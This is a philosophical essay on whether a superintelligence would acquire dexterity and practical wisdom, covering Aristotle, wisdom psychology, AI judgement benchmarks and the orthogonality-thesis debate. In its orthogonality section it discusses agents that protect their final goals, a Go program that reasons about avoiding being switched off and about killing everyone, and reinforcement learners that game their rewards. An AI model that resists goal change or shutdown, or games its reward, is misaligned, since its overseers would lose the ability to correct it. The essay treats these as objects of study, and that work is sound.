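Companies are also trying to collect data without robots. *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Figure decided to spend a billion dollars over a year paying people to film themselves doing chores. According to 腾讯科技, Figure says that Index gains about 35 minutes of new human experience every second. That is 2,100 years of data per year, so Index would reach 100,000 years in about 48 years even if it never grew faster.

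Those are not robot-years in Goldberg's sense, because film of someone's hands doesn't record the motor commands a robot would need to make the same movements. Goldberg thinks it won't be possible in the foreseeable future to recover exact finger movements from ordinary video. The jump from 9% to 56% suggests that robots can benefit from film without that precision, at least for chores that don't need it.

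Goldberg expects general-purpose robots to arrive eventually, and roboticists disagree mostly about how. The Robot Report describes a heated debate between those who want to collect more data and those who favour conventional engineering, in which people write the geometry and physics into the software. Goldberg would combine the two. Robots that can already do one useful job would do paid work while collecting data for the next job, as Waymo's driverless taxis do. A superintelligence could follow the same plan, and would presumably be better at the engineering than people are.

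### Touch

Brooks thinks that more data of the usual kind won't produce dexterity, because it leaves out touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fails several times to pick up a match, fumbles with the one she finally grasps, and takes about four times as long.

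Supporters of learning from video point out that neural networks mastered speech and images once they had enough data. Brooks replies that engineers first had to put that data into a suitable form. Speech recognition systems, for example, usually begin by splitting the raw microphone signal into frequency bands, using techniques that engineers had developed for telephones by working out which parts of a sound listeners need. Touch has no such history, and nobody has a good way to record, store or replay it. Brooks thinks companies that train robots on first-person video, as Figure's *Project Go-Big* proposes, are collecting the wrong data.

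The films from Umeå show how much touch helps, but they don't prove that dexterity requires it, because the woman did eventually light the match. But she still had feeling in the rest of her hand and a lifetime of practice with working fingertips, so a robot that had never felt anything might do much worse.

Figure's results don't refute Brooks either. Its robots now have touch sensors in their fingertips, but towels are Holson's example of something a robot can handle by sight, with a hand that only opens and closes. A robot trained mainly on video that could light a match or button a shirt would be strong evidence against Brooks's argument.

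Forecasts for humanoid robots differ widely. Scientific American contrasts Brooks, who wrote in September 2025 that the first profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away, with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who had called the problem "a few-years-away" one that March. Both men have a commercial interest, since Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots and Huang's makes the chips that humanoids use. Neither was predicting what a superintelligence could do. It might quickly design a way to record touch, but people or machines would still have to build the device and press it against many objects.

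### Experiments that thinking can't replace

Hardware takes time to make and test. Brooks reports that nobody has yet built jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial use. The most direct way to test whether a finger will last 5,000 hours is to run it for that long, which takes about seven months. Engineers can speed up such tests by working the parts harder, but some faults appear only in normal use.

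The time needed for manufacturing and testing would limit how much a superintelligence's faster thinking could speed up the development of robotic hands. Suppose that each new version of a hand takes a year, with eight months for design and analysis and four for manufacturing and testing. A superintelligence that did the design and analysis instantly would still need four months for each version, so ten versions would take a little over three years instead of ten. It could reduce this time by testing many designs at once, needing fewer attempts, or improving the manufacturing.

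Narayanan notes that new technologies also spread slowly. Electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories, and Waymo began testing cars on public roads more than 15 years ago. These delays are less relevant here because they partly reflect the time needed to replace equipment and win customers. A superintelligence would have physical skill as soon as it could control a few robots well, even if robots were not yet widely used.

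The disagreement is therefore mainly about the third premise, particularly how much physical experience general dexterity requires. A superintelligence might go from clumsy to skilled in months if it could work out most of what it needed from existing films, physics and a few well-chosen experiments. But if dexterity depends on a huge number of details about friction, cloth and wet glass that nobody can deduce, even a perfect researcher would have to wait for the robots to gather them.

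The way people learn supports the first view. Today's robots do poorly on new combinations of familiar tasks, which supports the second, but less strongly, because a superintelligence would try to replace the learning methods those robots use. It would probably acquire some skills before others. It should learn to make beds and stack shelves early, since robots can already do these tasks some of the time and sight provides nearly all the sensing they need. Surgery and violin playing would probably take longer because they need finer touch and better hands. Until then, the system would be something like the pure reasoner, able to explain exactly what a surgeon should do next but not to do it.

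## What practical wisdom is and how far machines show it

A surgeon needs practical wisdom to judge whether an operation is worth the risk for a particular patient, and to decide what to tell that patient beforehand. Manual skill doesn't help with either decision, and nobody can check the answers the way they would check a proof. Practical wisdom may be part of what Bostrom meant by "general wisdom" in 1998.

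### Aristotle's distinctions

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle lists five states of mind through which people reach the truth. Scientific knowledge concerns things that could not be otherwise, and someone who has it can prove what they know from first principles. Intuitive reason grasps those principles, and philosophic wisdom combines the two and applies them to the highest subjects. Craft is a reasoned ability to make things, such as houses. Practical wisdom is a "capacity to act with regard to human goods". People who have it deliberate well about how to live in general, not only how to stay healthy or grow strong.

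Practical wisdom differs from scientific knowledge, which concerns things nobody can change, because people deliberate only about what they can change. It differs from craft because making something serves a purpose beyond the activity, whereas acting well is its own purpose. Aristotle also distinguishes craft from practical wisdom by considering deliberate mistakes. A violin teacher who plays a wrong note on purpose, to show a pupil how it sounds, is a better violinist than one who plays it by accident, whereas someone who betrays a friend on purpose is not wiser than someone who lets a friend down by mistake.

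Cleverness is the ability to achieve whatever goal one has chosen, so a swindler and a good magistrate both need it. Aristotle thinks that practical wisdom requires cleverness because, as *Reason in Action in Aristotle* emphasises, a wise person has to carry out a good decision well, not just reach it.

Practical wisdom also requires good character, and Aristotle concludes that "it is impossible to be practically wise without being good". He argues that practical reasoning starts from a view of what is best, and that vice distorts this view. A man who loves money too much may reason faultlessly from the premise that profit matters most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s Ethics* explains that, for Aristotle, this man's fault lies in how he has trained his passions and not in his ability to reason. More reasoning power would not correct this fault if he always began from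 the same premise.

### Young mathematicians

Practical wisdom requires knowledge of particular things as well as general truths. In Aristotle's example, a man who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, is unlikely to make anyone healthier. A man who knows only that chicken is wholesome will do better.

Aristotle says that young people can be good mathematicians but not practically wise. A clever boy can quickly grasp the abstractions of mathematics, but practical wisdom requires knowing particulars, which people learn through years of experience. In subjects that depend on experience, he says, the young "merely use the proper language" without real conviction.

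The development of AI fits the first half of this remark, since Claude contributed to the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis without having lived a life. A sceptic might think the comment about language also describes chatbots well. But language models may have experience of particulars, at least at second hand, because they learn from enormous numbers of letters, diaries, case histories and quarrels, which cover far more situations than anyone meets in a lifetime.

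This record often omits what happened afterwards. Someone who asks strangers online whether to leave a marriage may never report how it went. An experienced doctor has given bad news, seen how it affected the patient and given it differently the next time. A model could learn in a similar way if developers recorded what happened after it gave advice, but the results of important decisions can take years to appear.

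### A frightened patient

Suppose a scan suggests that a 58-year-old woman has cancer. Seven in ten such scans are right, and a biopsy on Thursday will show whether this one is. She has come alone, her hands are shaking, and she asks her doctor whether it is bad. The doctor has to decide whether to tell her everything now.

| Capacity | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge, in the modern sense | How reliable the scan is and how the disease usually develops |
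| Craft | Performing the biopsy and producing a clear report |
| Cleverness | Getting whatever the doctor wants from the conversation, such as consent, calm or an early finish |
| Practical wisdom | Judging what would be good for this woman today, and noticing which facts bear on it |

Aristotle would not call the first row scientific knowledge, because he reserved that term for what is necessarily true, and a scan can be wrong.

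A wise doctor might notice that the woman has asked a direct question, that she has to drive home, and that her daughter could come tomorrow. The doctor could tell her honestly that the scan is worrying but not conclusive, ask how much more she wants to hear now, and arrange to talk again when her daughter is there. The same doctor would give every figure at once to a patient who wanted that.

No simple rule gives the right answer for both patients. "Always tell the whole truth immediately" would require the doctor to recite survival rates to someone about to drive, and "never frighten a patient" would sometimes require lying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle thought circumstances vary too much for any set of rules, however complicated, to solve every practical problem, though he believed a few rules, such as those against murder and theft, have no exceptions.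 He also thought wise people reach their decisions by reasoning, so the doctor should be able to explain the choice afterwards.

In *The New Science of Practical Wisdom*, Jotterand and Kim (2025) examine research that treats practical wisdom in medicine as a combination of moral perception, deliberation, emotion regulation and motivation. In this case, the doctor needs moral perception to notice that the woman is alone and that this matters, and deliberation to weigh her wish to know against her state of mind. Emotion regulation keeps the doctor's dread from making the answer vague, and motivation means caring more about serving her well than about ending the conversation.

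A doctor who cared only about avoiding complaints might say the same words as a wise one. Aristotle similarly says that people can do what a just person would do without being just. One transcript of a consultation therefore can't show whether a person or a machine is wise or merely clever. Observers would learn more from a case in which acting kindly was likely to bring a complaint.

### Practical intelligence and tacit knowledge

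The psychologist Robert Sternberg has argued that success outside school depends on *practical intelligence*, as distinct from the academic kind that IQ tests measure. Practical intelligence relies on *tacit knowledge*, which people need in order to succeed but are rarely taught directly, such as when to bring a manager bad news. In the 1980s Sternberg and Richard Wagner tested this knowledge by describing a problem at work and asking people to rate several possible responses. People scored higher the closer their ratings were to those of successful professionals. The scores were related to some measures of career success, but hardly at all to verbal reasoning.

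Sternberg and his colleagues later found that children in rural Kenya who knew more about herbal medicines tended to do worse on some academic tests. One possible reason is that children who spend more time learning things their village values have less time for schoolwork.

Gottfredson rejects Sternberg's theory in *Dissecting Practical Intelligence Theory* (2003), arguing that his evidence is too thin to establish a general practical intelligence separate from *g*. Many of the people he tested were managers or students at selective universities, and such selection weakens correlations with *g*, as it did among the Air Force recruits. She adds that *g* predicts performance in a wide range of jobs, so it can't be merely academic.

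Her criticism is a strong argument against a second general factor. Knowing about herbs and knowing how to handle a manager may be two kinds of specialised knowledge, with no common ability behind them. But tacit knowledge is still important, because even a highly intelligent newcomer to an office has to find out who really makes the decisions.

Even if Sternberg is right, practical intelligence is closer to Aristotle's cleverness than to practical wisdom. If successful managers got ahead by flattering their superiors, a candidate who recommended flattery would score well on Sternberg's test. He has a separate account of wisdom, the balance theory, which *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) compares with six other psychological accounts. In this theory, wise people use their knowledge for the common good, balancing their own interests against those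 of others and of society, and the short term against the long term.

### Wisdom as oversight of one's own thinking

Another account, the Berlin wisdom model, treats wisdom as expertise in the important and difficult matters of life. In one of its tasks, people consider what to do about a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away. Someone who just calls the idea crazy gets a low score. A high scorer accepts that marriage at 15 is usually a bad idea, then considers whether the girl might be terminally ill, have lost her parents or live in another culture, and how to talk to her.

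Johnson and colleagues think the theories differ less than they seem to, because all describe ways of handling problems that calculation can't solve. Some problems involve values with no common scale, such as honesty and comfort in the case of the frightened patient. In others, the choice will change what the person wants, as having a child does. In still others, nobody can list the possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities.

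People deal with these problems at two levels. *Object-level strategies* address the problem itself, and include rules of thumb, such as "put family relationships first", and stories about how events might unfold. People manage these strategies through *metacognition*, or oversight of their own thinking. They check whether they have the right information, choose between strategies that give conflicting advice, and reject results that make no sense.

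Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with Daphne, an imaginary world-class cardiologist who consults a much more junior colleague about a patient. Daphne shows intellectual humility by recognising that she does not understand the patient's symptoms. She asks the colleague, who knows the patient's history better, and accepts the colleague's view after considering whether anything unusual about the patient makes that knowledge less relevant. She has two sensible rules of thumb, "trust your own judgement" and "trust people who know more", and she shows wisdom by recognising which one fits the situation.

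In their 2025 paper, Johnson and colleagues judged that AI systems were weak at this kind of oversight. Language models often invented an answer instead of admitting ignorance, and they misjudged their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. *How to make wise AI systems* (2026), the University of Waterloo's announcement of the paper's publication, still described wisdom as falling behind AI's other capabilities.

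Karlan and Allen (2022), in *Engineered wisdom for learning machines*, also make metacognition central, and add breadth of knowledge. They give the example of a professor who knows one field well and pontificates badly about others. He lacks breadth and doesn't realize it. They regard wisdom as nothing more than a set of such components, each of which comes in degrees. A tennis player could be wise about tennis but foolish about money, or even wiser about her forehand than her backhand.

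This makes wisdom much easier to study than it is on Aristotle's view, and it would allow a machine to be partly wise. The drawback is that a con artist might have most of the components. A good one knows the limits of his own story, sees the situation from the victim's point of view and prepares for several ways it might go wrong. Some psychologists avoid this result by requiring wise thinking to be morally grounded. Karlan and Allen take no position on how deeply ethics enters into wisdom, so on their account the con artist might count as wise about fraud, while Aristotle would call him clever rather than wise.

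### No stakes and no upbringing

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes *reckoning* from *judgment*. Reckoning is calculation, which computers do very well. Judgment is deliberation that is committed to understanding the world correctly and acting responsibly in it. A doctor who handles the frightened patient badly may lie awake over it, because the patient matters to her. Smith argues that AI systems only reckon, because nothing matters to them.

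However, having something at stake can harm judgement as well as help it. A doctor may be evasive because she dreads lying awake, and Aristotle warns that pleasure and pain distort judgements about what to do. People can also judge well with nothing to lose, as good jurors do. So the stronger part of Smith's argument concerns caring, not personal risk. If caring requires feelings, whether machines can care depends on whether they can feel, and testing their advice will not settle that. But if caring means reliably checking one's beliefs against the facts and giving up those that prove wrong, it comes in degrees, and researchers can test for it.

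For Aristotle, a good character is a settled tendency to have the right feelings, and people acquire it through habits that begin in childhood. Developers train chatbots on examples of good conduct, which resembles forming habits. But this training may not produce any feelings, so a machine could behave like a well-brought-up person without having a good character.

### Nice teenagers

The philosophers Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, are willing to suppose that a machine could achieve this much. They call it "nice teenager level morality". A nice teenager wants to do the right thing and usually does it in familiar situations, but can't tell when to break a rule. They argue that machine learning can go no further:

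1. A machine-learning system acts on patterns in its training examples, or on rules that its developers gave it.
2. Practical wisdom includes judging which value should come first in a particular situation, such as honesty or kindness.
3. No rule or pattern determines this judgement for every situation.
4. Therefore no such system can have practical wisdom.

In one example from Groff and Symons, a man has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day, but then gets the chance to hear the band Primus, a lifelong wish that would mean staying away overnight. Groff and Symons think a mature adult could see that breaking the promise might be forgivable, while a teenager would insist that a promise is a promise. They expect the machine to give the teenager's answer. Developers could train it to keep promises and also to value important experiences, but it would need further training to decide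 between the two, and that training might conflict with something else.

They support this with Sparrow, a 2022 DeepMind chatbot which was trained to follow 19 rules and could not decide between those that conflicted. But developers can train a system on several values at once, using examples in which the values conflict and thoughtful people have explained their decisions. The system might then learn to weigh a promise differently depending on what is at stake, without any master rule. A chatbot can already suggest asking a neighbour to water the geraniums, which is better than either choice in the example.

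The third premise is true if a "rule" is something a person could write down. But a large neural network doesn't work by rules in that sense either, since nobody can write down how it weighs every detail of a case. To exclude neural networks, Groff and Symons need the stronger claim that wise decisions follow no regular pattern, not even one too complicated to state. They do believe this, since they think of practical wisdom as a power that can't be reduced to regular sequences of causes and effects.

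Many philosophers and scientists think that everything a human brain does follows physical regularities, including what it does when someone decides wisely. If they are right, regularity can't rule out wisdom in a machine unless it also rules it out in people. Groff and Symons reject this view of nature and admit that their conclusion depends on this. They also admit that the conclusion should not trouble followers of Kant or Mill, whose moral theories don't need Aristotle's distinction between a nice teenager and a wise adult.

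Their worry about conformism is more convincing and doesn't depend on metaphysics. Developers train chatbots to produce answers people are likely to approve of. Most people would at first reject some wise answers, and this training does little to reward a system for giving them.

### Choosing ends and noticing particulars

Another argument is that a machine can be clever but never wise, because wise people think about which ends to pursue, whereas a machine only finds means to ends that its designers have set.

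The contrast is too sharp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, for Aristotle, deliberation can include working out what a general end amounts to in the circumstances. Someone who wants to settle a dispute justly has to decide what would be just in that case. Similarly, a medical chatbot with the goal of helping patients would have to work out whether helping the frightened woman means informing her, comforting her or both. This is a limited kind of deliberation about ends, since the chatbot would not be asking whether to help her at all, but a good doctor doesn't usually ask that either. Aristotle holds that virtue, not deliberation, makes the goal right. The argument therefore doesn't show that a machine could never be wise, although the orthogonality thesis still allows a machine to have a goal that no good person would share.

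*Against Moral Deference* accepts that advanced machines could deliberate about both means and practical ends in a way that fits the context, but argues that they would still lack moral perception, the awareness of which details matter morally. This objection is serious for a text-only system, which receives only the details that somebody chose to write down. A frightened woman typing to a chatbot may not mention that her hands are shaking or that she is about to drive. A camera could show her hands, and a good question could reveal that she is about to drive. Researchers can test whether a system would ask that question.

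Karlan and Allen are more interested in making people wise in how they use machines than in making machines wise. They describe how one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a woman crossing a highway with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and the employee who should have been watching the road had mostly been looking at her phone. Karlan and Allen also blame the designers, who knew that the software could fail but did too little to prepare for a supervisor growing bored after hours of faultless driving. Better judgement by the designers or the employee might have saved the woman's life, even with the same software.

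### Tests of social and moral judgement

Language models do very well on written tests of emotional intelligence. The University of Geneva's *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?* reports that six AI systems, including ChatGPT, averaged 82% on tests, designed for people, of how to behave in emotionally charged situations. Human participants averaged 56%. PsyPost's *AI chatbots outperform humans in evaluating social situations, study finds* describes a similar experiment in which Claude, Microsoft Copilot and you.com's assistant were better than people at choosing the most effective response to a social situation.

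These results are good evidence that the models have the general knowledge that wisdom draws on. They are weaker evidence of moral perception, because whoever wrote each question has already picked out the relevant details and included the best response among the options. The comparison is also with average people, and most people aren't especially wise.

*PerSo* (2026) uses messier material, real conversations from ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The best language model did slightly better than the best human participant on the behavioural task, which tests skill in persuasion. But the best human was better than every model at inferring what people believed, intended and felt. Emotions were the hardest to infer for both people and models, perhaps because people arguing about an opinion don't always state their feelings.

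A model that persuades better than it understands has something like cleverness without the perception that should guide it. The benchmark doesn't measure whether changing a person's mind would be good for them, which is where wisdom differs most from persuasion.

Advice tests come closer to measuring concern for someone's good. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) collected 200 replies to 50 real posts from people seeking advice online. Some replies came from Reddit users and others from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5. Across more than 1,200 evaluations, expert raters preferred the models' advice on every dimension, even though the human replies included top-rated Reddit comments. The raters often recognised the models' replies as AI-generated but did not rate them lower for it.

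The raters also judged GPT-4o slightly better than the newer GPT-5 on almost everything except sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Their ratings might partly reflect a pleasant tone rather than good judgement. The test measures whether advice seems considerate and useful to an expert reader, but not what happens when someone follows it. A single reply to a post also gives little chance to seek missing information, as Daphne did when she consulted her colleague.

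*Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) uses a questionnaire to score models on practical wisdom itself. It reports 44 complete runs with nine families of models. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models averaged 90.4 for practical wisdom, 82.3 for truthfulness, 80.5 for justice, 78.0 for courage and 76.9 for temperance. Claude scored 89.3 for practical wisdom and 72.6 for temperance.

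This profile conflicts with Aristotle's account of virtue. He thought that anyone with practical wisdom has all the other virtues too, and that temperance preserves this wisdom by stopping pleasure and pain from corrupting a person's judgement. If he was right, nobody could be outstandingly wise but only moderately temperate. The profile probably arises because the questionnaire uses answers to dilemmas to measure how well a model recognises a wise choice. Those answers can't show what the model would do when acting wisely was difficult. It is also unclear what temperance would mean for a system that never gets hungry or drunk.

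### Finding out more and checking the result

Diagnosis tests one part of metacognition much better than questionnaires do, because a doctor has to decide what to find out next. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI described a study, published that month in *Science*, comparing its system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80%, against 47% for physicians.

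This is strong evidence that a machine can seek the information it needs, which Johnson and colleagues count as part of wisdom. But the test covers hardly any of the other parts. The goal was always to name the disease, so the system didn't have to decide whether a frail patient would want another test, or what to tell someone who was afraid of the answer. A system could get every diagnosis right and still handle the woman with the worrying scan very badly.

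On 17 November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which reports a test with far less structure. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. None of the models met that standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

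The models' mistakes are more informative than their scores. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and struggled to identify the most important findings. They preferred their own work to better work by people. Relying on a first attempt is a failure to check the result, and overrating one's own work is a lack of intellectual humility. Daphne would have made similar mistakes if she had trusted her first diagnosis and ignored her junior colleague.

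Epoch AI's tasks barely test the moral side of wisdom, since a poor research report rarely wrongs anyone. But they help explain why models can do so well on other tests. In Microsoft's cases, someone had already defined the problem and what would count as solving it. In Epoch AI's tasks, models had to judge for themselves which findings mattered and whether their work was good enough, and most everyday decisions require the same kind of judgment.

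Johnson and colleagues propose testing wisdom more directly, by giving systems new, detailed dilemmas and scoring their reasoning as well as their answers. Some dilemmas would concern the system's own conduct, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. People would do the scoring, or other models would if their scores agreed with people's. This would test several components together, but only as well as the raters could recognise them. If a system recommended telling the frightened patient something that no experienced doctor would have said, the raters would probably mark it down. They might be right, but they could not be sure without knowing how she and other patients fared afterwards.

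## Whether greater intelligence brings wisdom

An engineer planning a dam has to foresee which villages will flood, how the villagers will react and whether the concrete will still hold in eighty years. She might do all this very well while caring about the villagers only when their protests delay the work. Some people would call her wise, because they use the word for good judgement about means and consequences. Others would not, because they think wisdom also requires good ends, as Aristotle did when he distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness.

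Greater intelligence should improve judgement about consequences, since predicting them is a cognitive task. Whether it would also lead to better goals is much less clear. People disagree about whether a superintelligence would be wise mostly because some use "wisdom" to mean good judgement about consequences and others use it to mean having good goals.

### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued for the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, whereas an instrumental goal is a means to something else, as saving money is for most people. A brilliant agent might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach, or to make as many paperclips as possible. The thesis takes its name from geometry, where "orthogonal"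 means at right angles. If intelligence and final goals are the two axes of a graph, nearly every point on it represents a possible agent.

Bostrom defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". On this definition, the orthogonality thesis is hard to deny, because reasoning about means can serve any end. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

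One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover moral truths and that believing them would motivate it. David Hume's view that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire would answer this objection, but Bostrom does not rely on it. He argues that an agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or might be extremely intelligent and never form those beliefs.

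Bostrom also considers an imaginary man, invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who doesn't care about pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still plan superbly and so be intelligent in Bostrom's sense. If "intelligence" included recognising and acting on good reasons to have one goal rather than another, the thesis would be false by definition. Bostrom prefers the narrower meaning because he wants to predict what a system would do, and a system with irrational goals could still be very powerful.

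He adds that an intelligent agent would usually protect its final goals. A machine whose final goal is to make paperclips has a reason to keep that goal, because it would make fewer paperclips if the goal changed. But an agent might adopt honouring agreements as a final goal so that others would trust it, or it might already have the goal of becoming more compassionate.

The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible, not what is likely. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rightly criticizes people for concluding that hostile AI is probable because it is possible. Bostrom's argument shows that intelligence does not guarantee good ends, but not how often the two would occur together in the machines people actually build.

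### One word, two meanings

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to the way others use the thesis. They reconstruct the standard argument that AI could cause human extinction as follows:

1. AI may well become superintelligent, and people would then be unable to control it.
2. Intelligence at any level can accompany any goal.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

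Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true if read charitably, but that "intelligence" then means something different in each. In the first, it means *general intelligence*, the broad human kind. A system that surpassed people in virtually all domains would presumably surpass them at ethics and at reflecting on goals. In the second, it means *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find ways to achieve a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

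They then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises concern general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful. People sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones, so a superintelligence should be able to as well.

If both premises concern instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. A chess program finds excellent moves but takes nothing beyond the board into account. To be dangerous, it would have to realise, for example, that it cannot win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon argue that a system able to reason beyond the game in this way already has something like general intelligence, and they see no reason why it would not also question its own goals. Their imaginary Go program, AlphaGo+++, can work out that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning. They think it would be arbitrary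 to suppose that it could not also work out that some things matter more than Go.

Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that the Go program could ask whether anything matters more than winning, since a superintelligence could consider any thought that people can. But it would need a standard for comparing goals, and its only standard is winning. Almost any new goal would be worse by that standard than the one it has.

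Häggström does describe a case in which a machine would change its goal. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy a paperclip maximiser, along with every paperclip it can find, unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it agrees, the other AI will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips for it. The maximiser agrees because there will be more paperclips than if it refused.

He is less convincing when he suggests that the Go program would think it *false* that killing everyone has negative utility, because to such a program "negative utility" would mean fewer wins. A system that understood human language would know what people mean when they call killing wrong, and it might agree that killing is wrong in that sense. His argument that the system could know this and not care is stronger.

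The comparison with people is also weaker than Müller and Cannon suggest. People have many goals and often revise one because it conflicts with others, as when a parent turns down a promotion to spend more time at home. A machine with a single final goal would have no other goal to weigh against it. Human experience may be a better guide to a system that has learned many values from human writing.

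Müller and Cannon therefore show that defining intelligence as means-ends reasoning cannot establish that a generally intelligent system would keep a bad goal. They do not show that it would give one up, and they acknowledge that their whole argument may be wrong.

### Working out what one wants

A more ambitious argument comes from Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, who thinks that a superintelligence with a complex goal would have to reason about its ends:

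1. Any fairly complex goal leaves many questions open. A machine that is supposed to maximise paperclips needs to know whether staples count, and whether clips still count once it has turned all the paper, and everyone who might use it, into more clips.
2. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the machine has to learn what its goal is.
3. It can't learn this by consulting a deeper goal, because the deeper goal would then be its real final goal. It has to look for coherence, meaning the interpretation that fits best with everything else it believes and wants.
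4. A coherent agent's goals must fit with those of its future versions. Software can copy and alter itself, so there is no sharp line between its future self and its other successors, or between its past self and its predecessors, who include its human designers.
5. To work out its own goals, the machine must therefore take account of its designers' goals, and of other people's, since there is no sharp line between those either.
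6. Looking for a coherent way to satisfy everyone's goals is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

The paperclip maximiser would then understand why people want paperclips and would make useful ones.

To support the fourth step, Petersen uses the philosopher Sharon Street's version of Parfit's example. A woman called Hortense books a painful operation for next Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified on Tuesday and cancel, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital. Her goals seem to change twice a week, and Bostrom says an intelligent agent would try to prevent such changes. Some strange goals can therefore make a person worse at planning.

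Not all bad ends have this effect. Someone who wants paperclips on Monday can want them just as much on Tuesday. Petersen himself mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's reply that a Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible could be perfectly coherent.

The first two steps are plausible, but the fifth is weak. Two things can differ even when no sharp line separates them, as day and night do. A historian can work out in detail what a general wanted without coming to want it too. A machine might likewise study its designers' intentions to find out what "paperclip" means and ignore the rest of their wishes. Language models have learned from ordinary text that a staple is not a paperclip, without having to weigh everyone's interests.

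Petersen concedes that his argument would not apply to a simple enough goal. For example, programmers might specify an object's exact alloy, shape and size and tell the machine to make as many as possible. He estimates that the chance of superintelligences automatically being ethical is about 30%, because his claims are much less likely to all be true than any one of them is. If an argument had six independent steps, each with an 82% chance of being right, the chance that all six were right would be about 30%.

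### Knowing what is right and not caring

Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), accepts that a superintelligence might be the best moral philosopher in the world, able to say correctly what anyone ought to do and to write excellent papers on ethics. But the orthogonality thesis concerns final goals, not moral reasoning. If the system wanted only paperclips, knowing ethics would give it no reason to want anything else. Dung is replying mainly to Müller and Cannon, but the same distinction counts against Petersen's fifth step, because knowing other people's goals is different from sharing them.

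The philosopher Peter Railton, citing research on psychopaths, suggests that learning to respond to facts and learning to respond to what matters ethically may depend on each other. If so, removing a machine's moral sensitivity might be hard to do without damaging its general intelligence. Dung replies that this concerns moral abilities, not goals. That reply seems too quick, because a machine might learn to understand people's concerns partly by acquiring some of them. Whether it would is an empirical question. Dung grants that the same is true of a related question, whether developers could train general problem-solving ability with any reward they chose.

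Another argument for moral superintelligence assumes that objective moral truths exist, that a superintelligence could discover them, and that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right is motivated to do it. Philosophers call the third claim *moral internalism*. Häggström calls a similar combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, but only 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, so at most 41% could have favoured both.

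Dung argues that even a strong form of internalism would not make a superintelligence safe, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. A professor might lecture flawlessly on our duties to strangers but feel no inclination to help any. Internalists accept that such a person could exist, but say that she isn't sincerely judging that she ought to help. Likewise, if a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then killed everyone, internalists could conclude only that it hadn't meant what it said.

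This reply defeats any attempt to make superintelligence moral by definition. It doesn't rule out Häggström's stronger possibility, that moral truths would in fact compel any sufficiently intelligent agent to act on them. However, nobody has shown how they would.

Dung finds some positive evidence for the orthogonality thesis in reinforcement learning, because developers can train a system to pursue almost any reward they choose. Some programs have become very skilled at something pointless, scoring highly in video games by going round in circles and collecting points instead of playing as the designers intended. But these programs are narrow, and Dung leaves open whether skill and goals would be similarly independent in a system that could solve a wide range of real problems.

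### Wisdom and intelligence in people

If intelligence improved people's goals, more intelligent people should tend to be wiser. In a short summary of the paper, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. But the regime persecuted Jewish scientists, including Einstein, and drove them from their posts, so many great scientists had a reason to oppose it that required no special moral insight.

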